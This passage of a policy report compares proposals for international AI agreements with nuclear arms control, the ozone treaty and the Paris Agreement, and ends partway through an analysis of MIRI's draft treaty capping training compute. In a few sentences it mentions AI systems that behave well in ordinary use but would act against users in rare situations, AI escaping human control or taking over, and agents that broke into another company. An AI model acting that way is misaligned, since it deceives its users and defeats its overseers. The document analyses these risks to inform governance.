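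Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump ignored the offer and called for a new treaty that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, said a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). China has expanded its arsenal from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, but still refuses three-way talks on reductions because the United States and Russia have far more warheads. Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that by August Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

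Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had used the same words in the White House's *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022), less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

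### How much of a solution this was

The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in the mid-1980s. Geo News cites a count of 12,241 for January 2025, a fall of more than 80%, with the United States and Russia holding 90% of the remainder. Some of the fall came from the treaties, but much of it came from the end of the Cold War, when both governments retired weapons they no longer wanted, including many that were not counted under any treaty.

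The United States and Russia each still have about 1,700 warheads deployed on long-range systems, enough to destroy the other as a functioning country. Their treaties made the competition cheaper and more predictable while relations between the two governments were good enough, but they were weakest when relations were bad, and they never removed the possibility of nuclear war. The NPT did somewhat better, since its inspections have continued in most of the world through several periods of bad relations.

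An AI agreement of the same quality would leave several powers with dangerous systems, under limits that any of them could abandon. That might be tolerable if the main danger were misuse by smaller states or terrorists, but much less reassuring if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe.

### Baker's case for qualified optimism

Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, asks whether inspectors could verify an AI treaty. He compares verification under three types of nuclear agreement: non-proliferation treaties, US-Russian arms limits, and bans on nuclear tests. The test bans rely mainly on remote sensors, including a network of about 300 stations that monitor for explosions and sample the air. That network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. For each type of agreement, the strongest verification system in wide use had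 no known major failures, though weaker predecessors failed.

He then examines governments' objections to nuclear inspections and asks whether AI inspections would face worse ones. He considers only the training of AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and assumes the chips contain a mechanism for checking their use, such as a log that reveals tampering. He finds three main obstacles in this narrow case.

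- Secrecy: Governments would have to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states have already disclosed their civil nuclear sites, and the two superpowers told each other where their missile bases were.
- Cost: His rough calculations put the direct cost of inspections at or below what states accept for nuclear safeguards.
- Lack of precedent: The IAEA began with research reactors and took decades to extend its reach, so an AI system could also start small.

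He concludes that these problems would be about as manageable as the nuclear ones, but only after researchers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and governments set up a limited inspection system that they can strengthen quickly. Whether these technical methods exist matters for the draft treaties that depend on them.

Baker calls a difficulty manageable if some nuclear system worked despite one at least as great, but no single nuclear system faced all of these difficulties. The states that opened their whole territory to the IAEA had no nuclear weapons to protect, while the superpowers, which did, allowed only a limited number of visits to declared sites. An AI treaty might require the leading military powers to accept something close to whole-territory access. The Additional Protocol's clean record also rests on little evidence, since Iran is the only state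 known to have pursued nuclear weapons with the protocol in force.

Like Afina and Lewis, Baker accepts that AI leaves no physical traces like those that exposed Iran. He adds that nuclear inspectors never had to judge software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards, while nobody has an equivalent method for detecting that an AI system will cause harm. The lack of such a method is a serious problem for a treaty that bans dangerous models, but it matters less for one that limits chips or training runs, which have physical quantities that can be measured.

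### The transparency trade-off

An inspection method can work well and still be unacceptable to the state being inspected. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control in general. In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to be sure that it doesn't. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much about the first state's defences that the second is tempted to exploit what it learns.

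Their condition for deterring a cheat is fairly simple. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ the chance that the other side detects the effort if it has not yet succeeded. Let k be the cost of the effort, G the gain from success, and S the reward for compliance, which the cheat loses if the other side finds out. Leaving aside the lower value of later payoffs, the state complies if

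[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

If S = 10, G = 40, k = 1 and λ = 10% (invented values), the right-hand side is 3 and the left-hand side is 1 + 9τ, so the chance of detection must be at least 22% in each period. The parties don't need inspectors if spies and satellites can provide that chance. If spies and satellites can provide only 10%, the parties need inspections, and the inspected state has to worry about what else the inspectors will see.

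The result depends on speed. If λ is 50%, the right-hand side rises to 19 while the left can never exceed 10, so even certain detection would not deter a cheat. Coe and Vaynman assume periods short enough to keep λ small, which is reasonable for armies and missiles but may not be for AI if a secret project could gain a decisive advantage between two inspections.

They find the trade-off in three historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had nothing to hide, because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count reliably. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only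 weapons that each side could monitor from outside, and the two sides agreed to inspections in the rare cases where both thought these would reveal little that could hurt them.

AI could make the trade-off worse. Inspectors inside a data centre might learn how a company trains its models, steal a trained model or find out what the armed forces use it for. Emery‑Xu and colleagues add that cyber weapons get almost all their value from secrecy. A state that shows its rival a list of its cyber weapons therefore loses most of their value, whereas artillery shells work just as well after inspectors have counted them.

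Soft covers let New START inspectors count a missile's warheads without seeing their design. A comparable method for AI would show how much computing power a training run had used, but nothing about the resulting model. It would help verify limits on training but do little to verify limits on military use.

The political side of the trade-off may also change over time. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements between rivals possible (summarised by New Books Network, 2026). Advocates therefore have a reason to prepare a workable inspection plan before such an opportunity arises.

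### Technologies without a substitute

Even perfect inspection would be useless if the major powers refused to restrain themselves. Emery‑Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology with no ready substitute. If they are right, limits on advanced AI would be unprecedented.

Several agreements fit the claim. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, they still had missiles on submarines and aircraft. When they stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere, they tested underground. They signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972, when both had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and the Soviet Union then broke it with a huge secret programme. South Africa gave up nuclear weapons without replacing them, but it was not a major power.

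The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, part of the SALT I package, is the harder case. It capped missile defences, and nothing else could shoot down an incoming warhead. Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that the threat of retaliation substituted for defence, and that the systems of the time did not work well. But if retaliation counts as a substitute, the claim becomes difficult to disprove, since a government that gives up a weapon will nearly always have some other way to protect itself.

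The world has seen few technologies this powerful, so the lack of a precedent is only moderate evidence. For AI, the substitute for a forbidden system might be a permitted one that is slightly less capable. Armies and companies could get much of what they want from AI under a high capability limit, and they would lose little by accepting the limit if they doubted that anyone could control more capable systems. They would stop accepting it if a rival seemed likely to control such systems.

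### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI proposed an international body like the IAEA to oversee projects to develop superintelligence above some threshold of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers deploy their models.

Altman's list of powers goes beyond what the IAEA does under the NPT. IAEA safeguards inspectors check whether nuclear material is where a state says it is. They do not have to decide whether a reactor design is safe enough to switch on, and they cannot stop anyone from building one. A body with the powers Altman lists would have to make contested technical judgements about the most valuable products of the world's largest companies.

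An IAEA for AI would also have to work in the countries where the IAEA has the least authority. Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out that the agency's model applies largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything as invasive. The United States and China lead in AI, and both keep their nuclear weapons outside IAEA inspection. New START, in which each side inspects the other under equal quotas, is the more relevant model for them. An IAEA for AI would be more useful for checking other countries.

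Klyman and Piliero also compare chips with enriched uranium. The comparison holds best at the point of manufacture, where chips may even be easier to track, because fewer companies and countries can make the best chips than can mine or process uranium.

After that the similarity weakens. A state that wants to turn reactor fuel into a bomb has to remove it or enrich it further, and both leave signs. Chips can switch from a permitted task to a forbidden one without moving. Inspectors may also have little time to detect a violation. Suppose a treaty banned training runs that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would pass that limit in about 29 days. Inspectors who came once a month, as they do for separated plutonium, might arrive after the run had finished and the developer had copied the model to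 many other places.

An AI agency would also have to keep lowering its significant quantity, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing that a given capability needs. Each reduction would bring more companies and ordinary uses under inspection. The IAEA could use the same 8 kg of plutonium for decades because physics determines how much a bomb needs, even if critics think it should have chosen a smaller amount.

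Emery‑Xu and colleagues think the only multilateral option with a strong precedent is a non-proliferation regime, which would leave the most advanced AI with a few leading powers. They call it "NPT+" because those powers would also agree on norms for using the technology. One way to limit the spread is to let people use a model through an online interface while the developer keeps the only copy. This could reduce misuse considerably, but it would do little about loss of control if the leading powers kept racing.

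NPT+ would also need to offer something to states that agreed not to have frontier models, the most capable AI at a given time. Under the NPT, states that gave up nuclear weapons could still have nuclear power stations, and most had little economic reason to want more. Without frontier models, however, a state might lose a large part of its future growth. The states leading in AI would therefore have to offer far more than the nuclear powers did in 1968, when many governments already doubt that the nuclear powers have kept their side of that deal.

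## The ozone treaty and the Paris Agreement

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has helped to slow global warming, but by much less than its members said they wanted. Scientists had already identified the remedy in both cases, so the difference in results must have another cause.

### How the Montreal Protocol worked

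Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later about two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol. At first it required them only to halve their use of CFCs over about a decade. Later amendments banned CFCs from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 in poorer ones.

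A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. The same companies could make the replacements. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, but in 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so no company wanted to switch alone. A rule that also bound its competitors removed this problem, and companies with good research departments could expect to profit. Many of the replacements turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down as well.

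The United States had good reason to cut its CFCs whatever other countries did. The economist Scott Barrett cites a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that the Montreal Protocol would bring Americans about $3.6 trillion in long-run benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States acted alone, it would still gain about $1.4 trillion for the same cost. These figures rest on assumptions about more than a century of future harm, but acting alone would still be worthwhile unless the estimated benefit was more than 60 times too high.

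Other countries had less to gain, so the negotiators gave them further reasons to join. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members or import products such as refrigerators that contained them. A country that stayed out therefore lost export markets, and lost more as more countries joined. China and India still held out because they expected to need cheap refrigeration. In 1990 the rich countries agreed to create a fund that pays poorer members the extra cost of switching from CFCs, and China and India then joined. Every UN member state now belongs to the protocol.

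Scientists can detect cheating on the ozone treaty from a distance by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again. The violation went on for years before anyone reported it, but ozone loss builds up slowly, so the delay did limited harm.

Chlorine levels in the upper atmosphere have fallen since the 1990s, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. A 2022 UN scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because the CFCs already in the air take decades to break down.

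### The carbon budget

Climate change has a known remedy too. Carbon dioxide (CO2) stays in the air so long that warming depends mainly on total emissions to date, and the relationship is nearly linear. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that every 200 billion tonnes of CO2 adds about 0.1°C, according to the summary of its annual report in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Any temperature limit therefore leaves a roughly fixed amount that people can still emit, called the carbon budget.

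The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) estimates the remaining budget for 1.5°C of warming at 150 billion tonnes and projects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes this year. At that rate, the budget would last about three and a half years. UNEP's rule of thumb is consistent with this budget, since another 150 billion tonnes would add about 0.075°C to the roughly 1.4°C of warming so far, bringing the total close to 1.5°C.

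Each 200 billion tonnes of CO2 emitted after the budget runs out would add another 0.1°C, the same as before, until net emissions fall to about zero. Late action therefore still helps. In one UNEP scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, but people would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air, and UNEP is unsure whether they can.

A tonne of CO2 does the same damage wherever it comes from, so governments can tax it, set a cap and let companies trade permits, or subsidise cleaner replacements. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that UNEP analysed more than 220 policy evaluations and found that carbon taxes and trading schemes were associated with emissions 5–13% lower than they would otherwise have been.

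Climate policy thus does well on most of the five tests. Detection is adequate, since governments can estimate one another's emissions from fuel statistics and satellites. The main gap is in military emissions. Armed forces produce roughly 5.5% of the world's emissions and do not have to report them, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable*. Most countries would also gain if all complied, although some oil exporters might not. Yet global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2, about the same as in 2024.

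### Free-riding and self-enforcing treaties

The usual explanation is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing its cost. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of the world.

Barrett's theory in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) starts from the fact that there is no world government to force countries to join a treaty or stay in it. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that, given how the other countries would respond, no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

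A simplified version of his model has 100 identical countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 4.5 and gives every country, including itself, a gain of 1. The treaty's members cut only if this benefits them as a group. Four members would not cut, because each would gain 4 and lose 4.5. Five members would cut, because each would gain 5 and come out 0.5 ahead. If one of the five left, the other four would stop cutting and the leaver would lose its 0.5, so all five stay. A sixth country would not join, because it already gains 5 without cutting and would come out only 1.5 ahead as a member.

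| Cost of a cut to each country | Countries that cut | Payoff to each country that cuts | Payoff to each outsider | Payoff to each if all cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 95.5 |
| 59.5 | 60 | 0.5 | 60 | 40.5 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 99.1 | None remain | 99.1 |

The first two rows show Barrett's most discouraging result. The treaty attracts only 5 members when full cooperation would be worth 95.5 to each country, and 60 members when it would be worth much less. In the last row the cost is below 1, so every country cuts emissions for its own sake and nobody needs a treaty.

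The model helps explain the ozone case, although real countries are not identical and the exact numbers mean little. By the American estimate, the United States was in the position of the last row. For other countries, the trade restrictions made staying out of the treaty costly, and the fund lowered the cost of joining. The threat to restrict trade was also believable, since members that banned CFC products from abroad were protecting their own manufacturers as well as the ozone layer.

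Trade restrictions are harder to use for climate because almost every product takes some fossil energy to make. In 2015, William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, proposed a climate club of willing countries that would adopt a common minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all goods from non-members. In his simulations, a fairly small tariff was enough to hold a large club together at a moderate carbon price. The European Union (EU) has tried a narrower measure, a charge on the carbon emitted in making imports such as steel and cement. Many developing countries resent the charge and complained about it at the UN climate summit in November 2026, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network. The ozone negotiators had made their trade restrictions easier to accept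 by pairing them with money.

### From Kyoto to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries, averaging about 5% below their 1990 emissions for the period 2008–2012. Developing countries had no targets. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the following period, but it could avoid this by refusing a new target or leaving the treaty.

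The US Senate had voted 95–0 against a treaty of this kind before negotiators finished it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011. Japan and Russia then declined targets for the second period. Most of the countries that stayed in met their targets, but some targets were easy to meet because heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed after 1990. World emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015.

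In the Paris Agreement, governments gave up binding emissions targets to include nearly every country. Each country writes its own pledge to cut emissions and every five years submits a new one that should be stronger than the last. It also reports its emissions for others to review, and every five years the members assess their collective progress. A country has a legal duty to make a pledge but not to fulfil it, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish anyone. Barrett's model suggests that so many countries joined because a country loses little by joining a treaty that lets it choose its own obligations.

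The pledges are still far too weak. UNEP's report of October 2026 compares them with two scenarios, one that keeps warming below 2°C and one that exceeds 1.5°C only briefly and by as little as still seems possible. The table shows the cuts in each case, relative to 2025 emissions.

| Year | If countries fulfil their pledges | To stay below 2°C | To return to 1.5°C by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5–8% | 11% | 18% |
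| 2035 | 11–15% | 24% | 45% |

UNEP expects about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries fulfil their pledges and keep up similar efforts. If they also met their net-zero targets, warming would be about 2.1°C. Only six members of the G20, a group of large economies, are likely to meet their own targets for 2030. India is one of the six, but it set its target relative to the size of its economy, so its total emissions can keep rising.

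The United States has found the Paris Agreement easy to leave. It joined in 2016, withdrew during Donald Trump's first term and rejoined under Joe Biden in February 2021, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Trump then gave notice again, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, the date announced in the United Nations' notice to the other parties, *United States of America* (2025). On 27 February 2027 the country will also leave the 1992 convention on which the Paris Agreement rests, according to a similar United Nations notice, *United States of America* (2026). A member can leave either treaty with only one year's notice.

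UNEP's measure of the gap between countries' pledges and their policies seemed to improve after the American withdrawal, largely because UNEP no longer counted the American pledge. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, by far the largest increase of any country, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. The Global Carbon Project expects American fossil CO2 emissions to fall by 1.3% in 2026, mainly because the country is burning less coal. Leaving the agreement therefore did not immediately raise emissions, which suggests that membership had not been restraining them much.

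The remaining members have trouble agreeing too. Their summit in Antalya, Türkiye, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall deal, because it needed consensus and the EU and several vulnerable countries rejected a text that did not mention fossil fuels, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports. Delegates did settle 36 smaller items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

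### Cheap solar power

Projected warming under current policies has nevertheless fallen by about 1°C since 2015, partly because clean energy became cheap. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, puts the 1975 price of solar panels at about 400 times the recent price. Lithium-ion batteries now cost roughly 90% less than in 2010. Solar capacity has grown seven times faster than UNEP's 2015 scenarios assumed. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in world energy demand, according to the Global Carbon Project.

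No treaty required governments to bring these prices down. Germany generously subsidized solar power in the 2000s, when it was still expensive, and Chinese manufacturers then produced panels on an enormous scale. Each doubling of total production has lowered the price of panels by roughly a fifth, so ten doublings cut it to about a ninth. Later buyers benefited from the German subsidies without paying for them. Free-riding on this kind of spending does no harm, because it spreads the technology.

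UNEP gives the Paris Agreement more credit, and in 2025 called its role "pivotal" in lowering projected warming and encouraging renewable energy, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*. This is plausible, because shared targets may have persuaded investors that demand for clean energy would last. But solar panels were already becoming much cheaper before 2015, and nobody can say with confidence how quickly their prices would have kept falling without the treaty.

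In terms of Barrett's model, cheap solar power moves countries towards the last row of the table, where each one cuts emissions out of self-interest. They have not reached it yet. Fossil CO2 emissions will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, but this is partly because the conflict in Iran has reduced oil use, and India's emissions are growing by 4.4%. Second Thoughts adds that companies often ignore insulation and other improvements that would save them money, so governments need some mandates even when the clean option is cheaper.

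### Comparisons with AI

Second Thoughts draws an optimistic lesson from this history. Many economists wanted a single price on carbon, but most of the progress came from a patchwork of efficiency standards, subsidies, research grants and rebates. AI safety may have to rely on a similar mix. The essay, from around 2023, advises campaigners to build organisations and political relationships first, and to win small victories such as a rule requiring watermarks on AI-generated content.

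A patchwork of climate policies works because the emissions cuts add up. A subsidy for heat pumps and a tax on coal each cut emissions by some number of tonnes, and every tonne helps. The effects of a watermark rule and a safety audit can't be added this way because they have no common unit, but several AI safeguards can still be better than one. If three safeguards each stop half of all dangerous incidents and fail independently, only one incident in eight gets past all of them. But if a clever enough system can evade all three by the same means, so that the same incidents get past each one, half still get through.

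For fraud, spam or job losses, this may be good enough, because society can recover from the incidents it fails to prevent. The essay concedes in a footnote that there is "no prize for partial success" against the most extreme risks. Timing is another difficulty. Governments took 36 years to get from the first World Climate Conference in 1979 to the Paris Agreement. Second Thoughts expects AI to move faster, possibly much faster, and suggests that regulation may have to slow it down if safety work cannot keep up. But regulators in one country could hardly do that alone, so governments would still have to agree.

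Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, thinks both problems now lack political will more than technical solutions. She quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, who had expected five years earlier that preventing AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals would take some profound insight. He now thinks researchers know about 40 measures, "none of which seem that hard", that would probably leave developers with much less of a problem.

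If Shlegeris is right, AI comes closer to passing the first test than it first seemed, because developers could take a list of precautions without first solving alignment. But precautions that work on one generation of systems may fail on the next, whereas avoiding a tonne of CO2 will always do about the same good. Dahlgren also notes that Shlegeris considers an AI takeover 40% likely. That estimate is easiest to reconcile with his view of precautions if he doubts that companies will take them.

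Dahlgren therefore describes AI safety as increasingly a problem of global coordination, like climate change. But the two may be different kinds of problem. A country usually gains by free-riding on climate policy, whatever other countries do. If leaders think AI is dangerous enough, it could instead be an assurance game, in which each country prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. Better information about the risk could then help more than it has for climate, where emissions continue even though governments broadly accept the science.

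AI also has no agreed equivalent of a tonne of CO2. The obvious candidate is compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI, and several proposals would limit it. But the same amount of compute can train a model that predicts the weather or one that breaks into computer networks. Second Thoughts points out that people can measure global warming objectively, but can't do the same for AI's capabilities, let alone its risks. A panel like the UN's climate science panel could help governments agree on what to measure, but it would first need a quantity that researchers know how to measure.

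The benefits of AI also go largely to those who race. Emitters get cheap energy, but a country's coal plants do not give it power over its rivals, so a government can tolerate some cheating on climate without fearing for its security. It can tolerate less on AI, because a rival's lead may also be a military one. On the other hand, the racers would share fully in the worst harm. Rich countries emit much of the world's CO2 while poorer ones suffer a large part of the damage, but an AI system that nobody could control would be as dangerous to its developer's country as to any other. A government that took this seriously would have reason enough to act alone, as the United States had in the ozone talks.

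The most serious difference is that AI harm could be sudden. Five years of delay on climate adds about 0.1°C of warming, and societies can adapt to part of the damage. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, developers could not go back and try a safer pace. Some AI harms build up gradually, and the comparison with climate works much better for those. But Second Thoughts warns that nobody knows how capable a system must be to escape human control, so governments cannot set a limit just below that point.

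The main advantage of regulating AI over regulating emissions is that fewer actors are involved. The G20 countries produce about three-quarters of the world's emissions, and China, the largest emitter, produces 32% of the fossil CO2. In AI, the United States and China control most of the computing power and have most of the leading developers, so the industry looks more like CFC production in 1987 than like the energy industry.

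In Barrett's model, an agreement is also easier to sustain when few countries are involved. Suppose only three countries matter and a cut costs each of them 2.5. None gains unless all three cut, so each knows that the agreement would end if it left. The United States could leave the Paris Agreement and still benefit from other countries' cuts, but if it left an AI agreement with China, it could hardly expect China to keep holding back. Better algorithms would erode the advantage of small numbers, though, and the Baruch Plan failed even though it needed the consent of only two great powers.

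### A safe technology that firms would choose

If safe AI were also the cheapest and most useful kind, developers would build it without an agreement, just as utilities now buy solar panels. *Second Thoughts* doubts that this will ever happen and suggests that nuclear non-proliferation may be a better model in this respect.

Companies already have a commercial reason to make AI systems reliable, because customers want systems that follow instructions and will not pay much for one that deletes their files or breaks the law on their behalf. What companies learn from this work may also help with alignment. But customers can judge only the behaviour they see, so a system that behaves well in ordinary use but would act against its users in some rare situation is as attractive to them as one that is safe in every situation, and it may be cheaper to make. Better reliability could also increase the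 danger by encouraging people to hand over more important decisions to AI. Solar power had no comparable drawback, because it lowers emissions whenever it replaces coal, whatever the buyer's motive.

Specialised systems are another candidate. A model that can only predict the shapes of proteins gives a drug company much of what it wants from AI without being able to plan or act in the world. Developers would choose such systems unprompted wherever these worked better or cost less, but would still have a strong incentive to build general systems, which can do many jobs and may eventually help design their own successors.

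The ozone case shows that governments can mandate a substitute even when it is more expensive. The replacements for CFCs cost more, but the difference was small enough for governments to require them of everyone. Doing the same for AI would mean lowering the extra cost of safety until a mandate became tolerable. Second Thoughts calls the dollar cost of AI safety trivial compared with that of rebuilding the world's energy system, but the dollar cost excludes the benefits people would lose by holding back unsafe systems. For a government in a race, those lost benefits probably outweigh the dollar cost, and cheaper safety methods would reduce them only if safe systems could do nearly as much as unsafe ones.

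Inspectors would also need a way to recognise the safe version. A chemist can tell a CFC from its replacement, but inspectors have no such test for AI. Barrett describes how governments avoided a similar problem with oil tankers. Early rules limited how much oily water a ship could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could check. From the 1970s governments instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which an inspector in port could see. As more ports required the tanks, more shipowners needed them, whether or not their own governments supported the rule.

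An AI version might require a developer to adopt some visible safeguard, such as chips that keep tamper-evident records, before selling its services in the largest markets. If the United States, China and the EU all required it, few companies could afford to lose those markets. However, the rule would cover only what a company sells, not systems it keeps for its own use, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into another company.

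## A draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

A limit on training would cover even the systems that AI companies keep for themselves, because every model must be trained before anyone can use it. The most detailed proposal for such a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty in fifteen articles, with a commentary on each.

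The draft treaty is meant to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could tell in advance whether a new model would meet that definition, so most of its articles restrict computing power, chips and research instead.

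### Who joins and who decides

The United States and China would join first and form an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. Both countries would have to agree to every decision, and they could amend the treaty without the consent of other members. Japan and the EU countries would therefore start with obligations but no vote. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

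Scher and colleagues give two states this much power because the treaty could not work without them. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The drafters admit that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to sign, and they outline a gradual route that starts with a joint declaration, moves on to advance notice of large training runs and ends with binding limits. The treaty is fairer than the Baruch Plan in that both leading powers would stop on the same terms. But the United States would give up a lead, which the Baruch Plan did not require until its final stage.

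### The limits on training

The treaty sets three limits on the number of operations (FLOP) in a training run. The highest is the "Strict Threshold", "above which training runs are prohibited".

| Name in the treaty | Training compute | Rule above this amount |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Developers need approval and accept monitoring |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | No further training of an existing model |
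| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | No training |

Developers had already exceeded the treaty's highest training limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, when the drafters chose it. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. The treaty would not require anyone to delete these models. Developers have released many of them openly, so governments could not recall the copies, but they could stop people from improving the models with large amounts of further training. The treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for this purpose.

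A developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body before any run above 10²² FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. The technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions, even above the ceiling, for systems such as medical tools and self-driving cars.

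Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They limit compute instead, which gives them the quantity that the second of the five tests requires. Nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, so they cautiously chose a low limit and describe their numbers as guesses.

### How long a hidden cluster would need

Each member would have 120 days to register every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and move it to a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely for permitted work. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

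A cluster of 16 H100 chips outside the system would need about two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, and a cluster of 1,000 would need less than 12 days. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. The drafters assume that training uses 50% of that capacity, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 chips would take 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) seconds.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | When the drafters expect clusters of this size to be on the register |
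|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |

The drafters' estimates imply that governments would miss the 120-day deadline for the smallest clusters. Missing it would matter less for those clusters because they are also the slowest.

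Clusters of about 1,000 chips are more of a problem. At the same price they would cost roughly $31 million, which is little for a state. Intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000. If another government raised its suspicions through the treaty's dispute procedure, the accused state would have five days to explain itself. If the council then ordered an inspection, the state would have another day to admit inspectors, and the training run would be half finished by then.

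A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's ceiling, would be weaker than many that already exist. With the same training methods, 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The low ceiling therefore gives inspectors time to catch a violator before the model becomes dangerous, as long as training methods do not improve.

### How better algorithms erode the ceiling

Training methods have been improving quickly. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that, for vision models, it halves every six months, which means it falls to a quarter each year. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, then after t years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what a run of 10²⁴ × rᵗ FLOP would have achieved at the start. The table also includes a slower rate for comparison.

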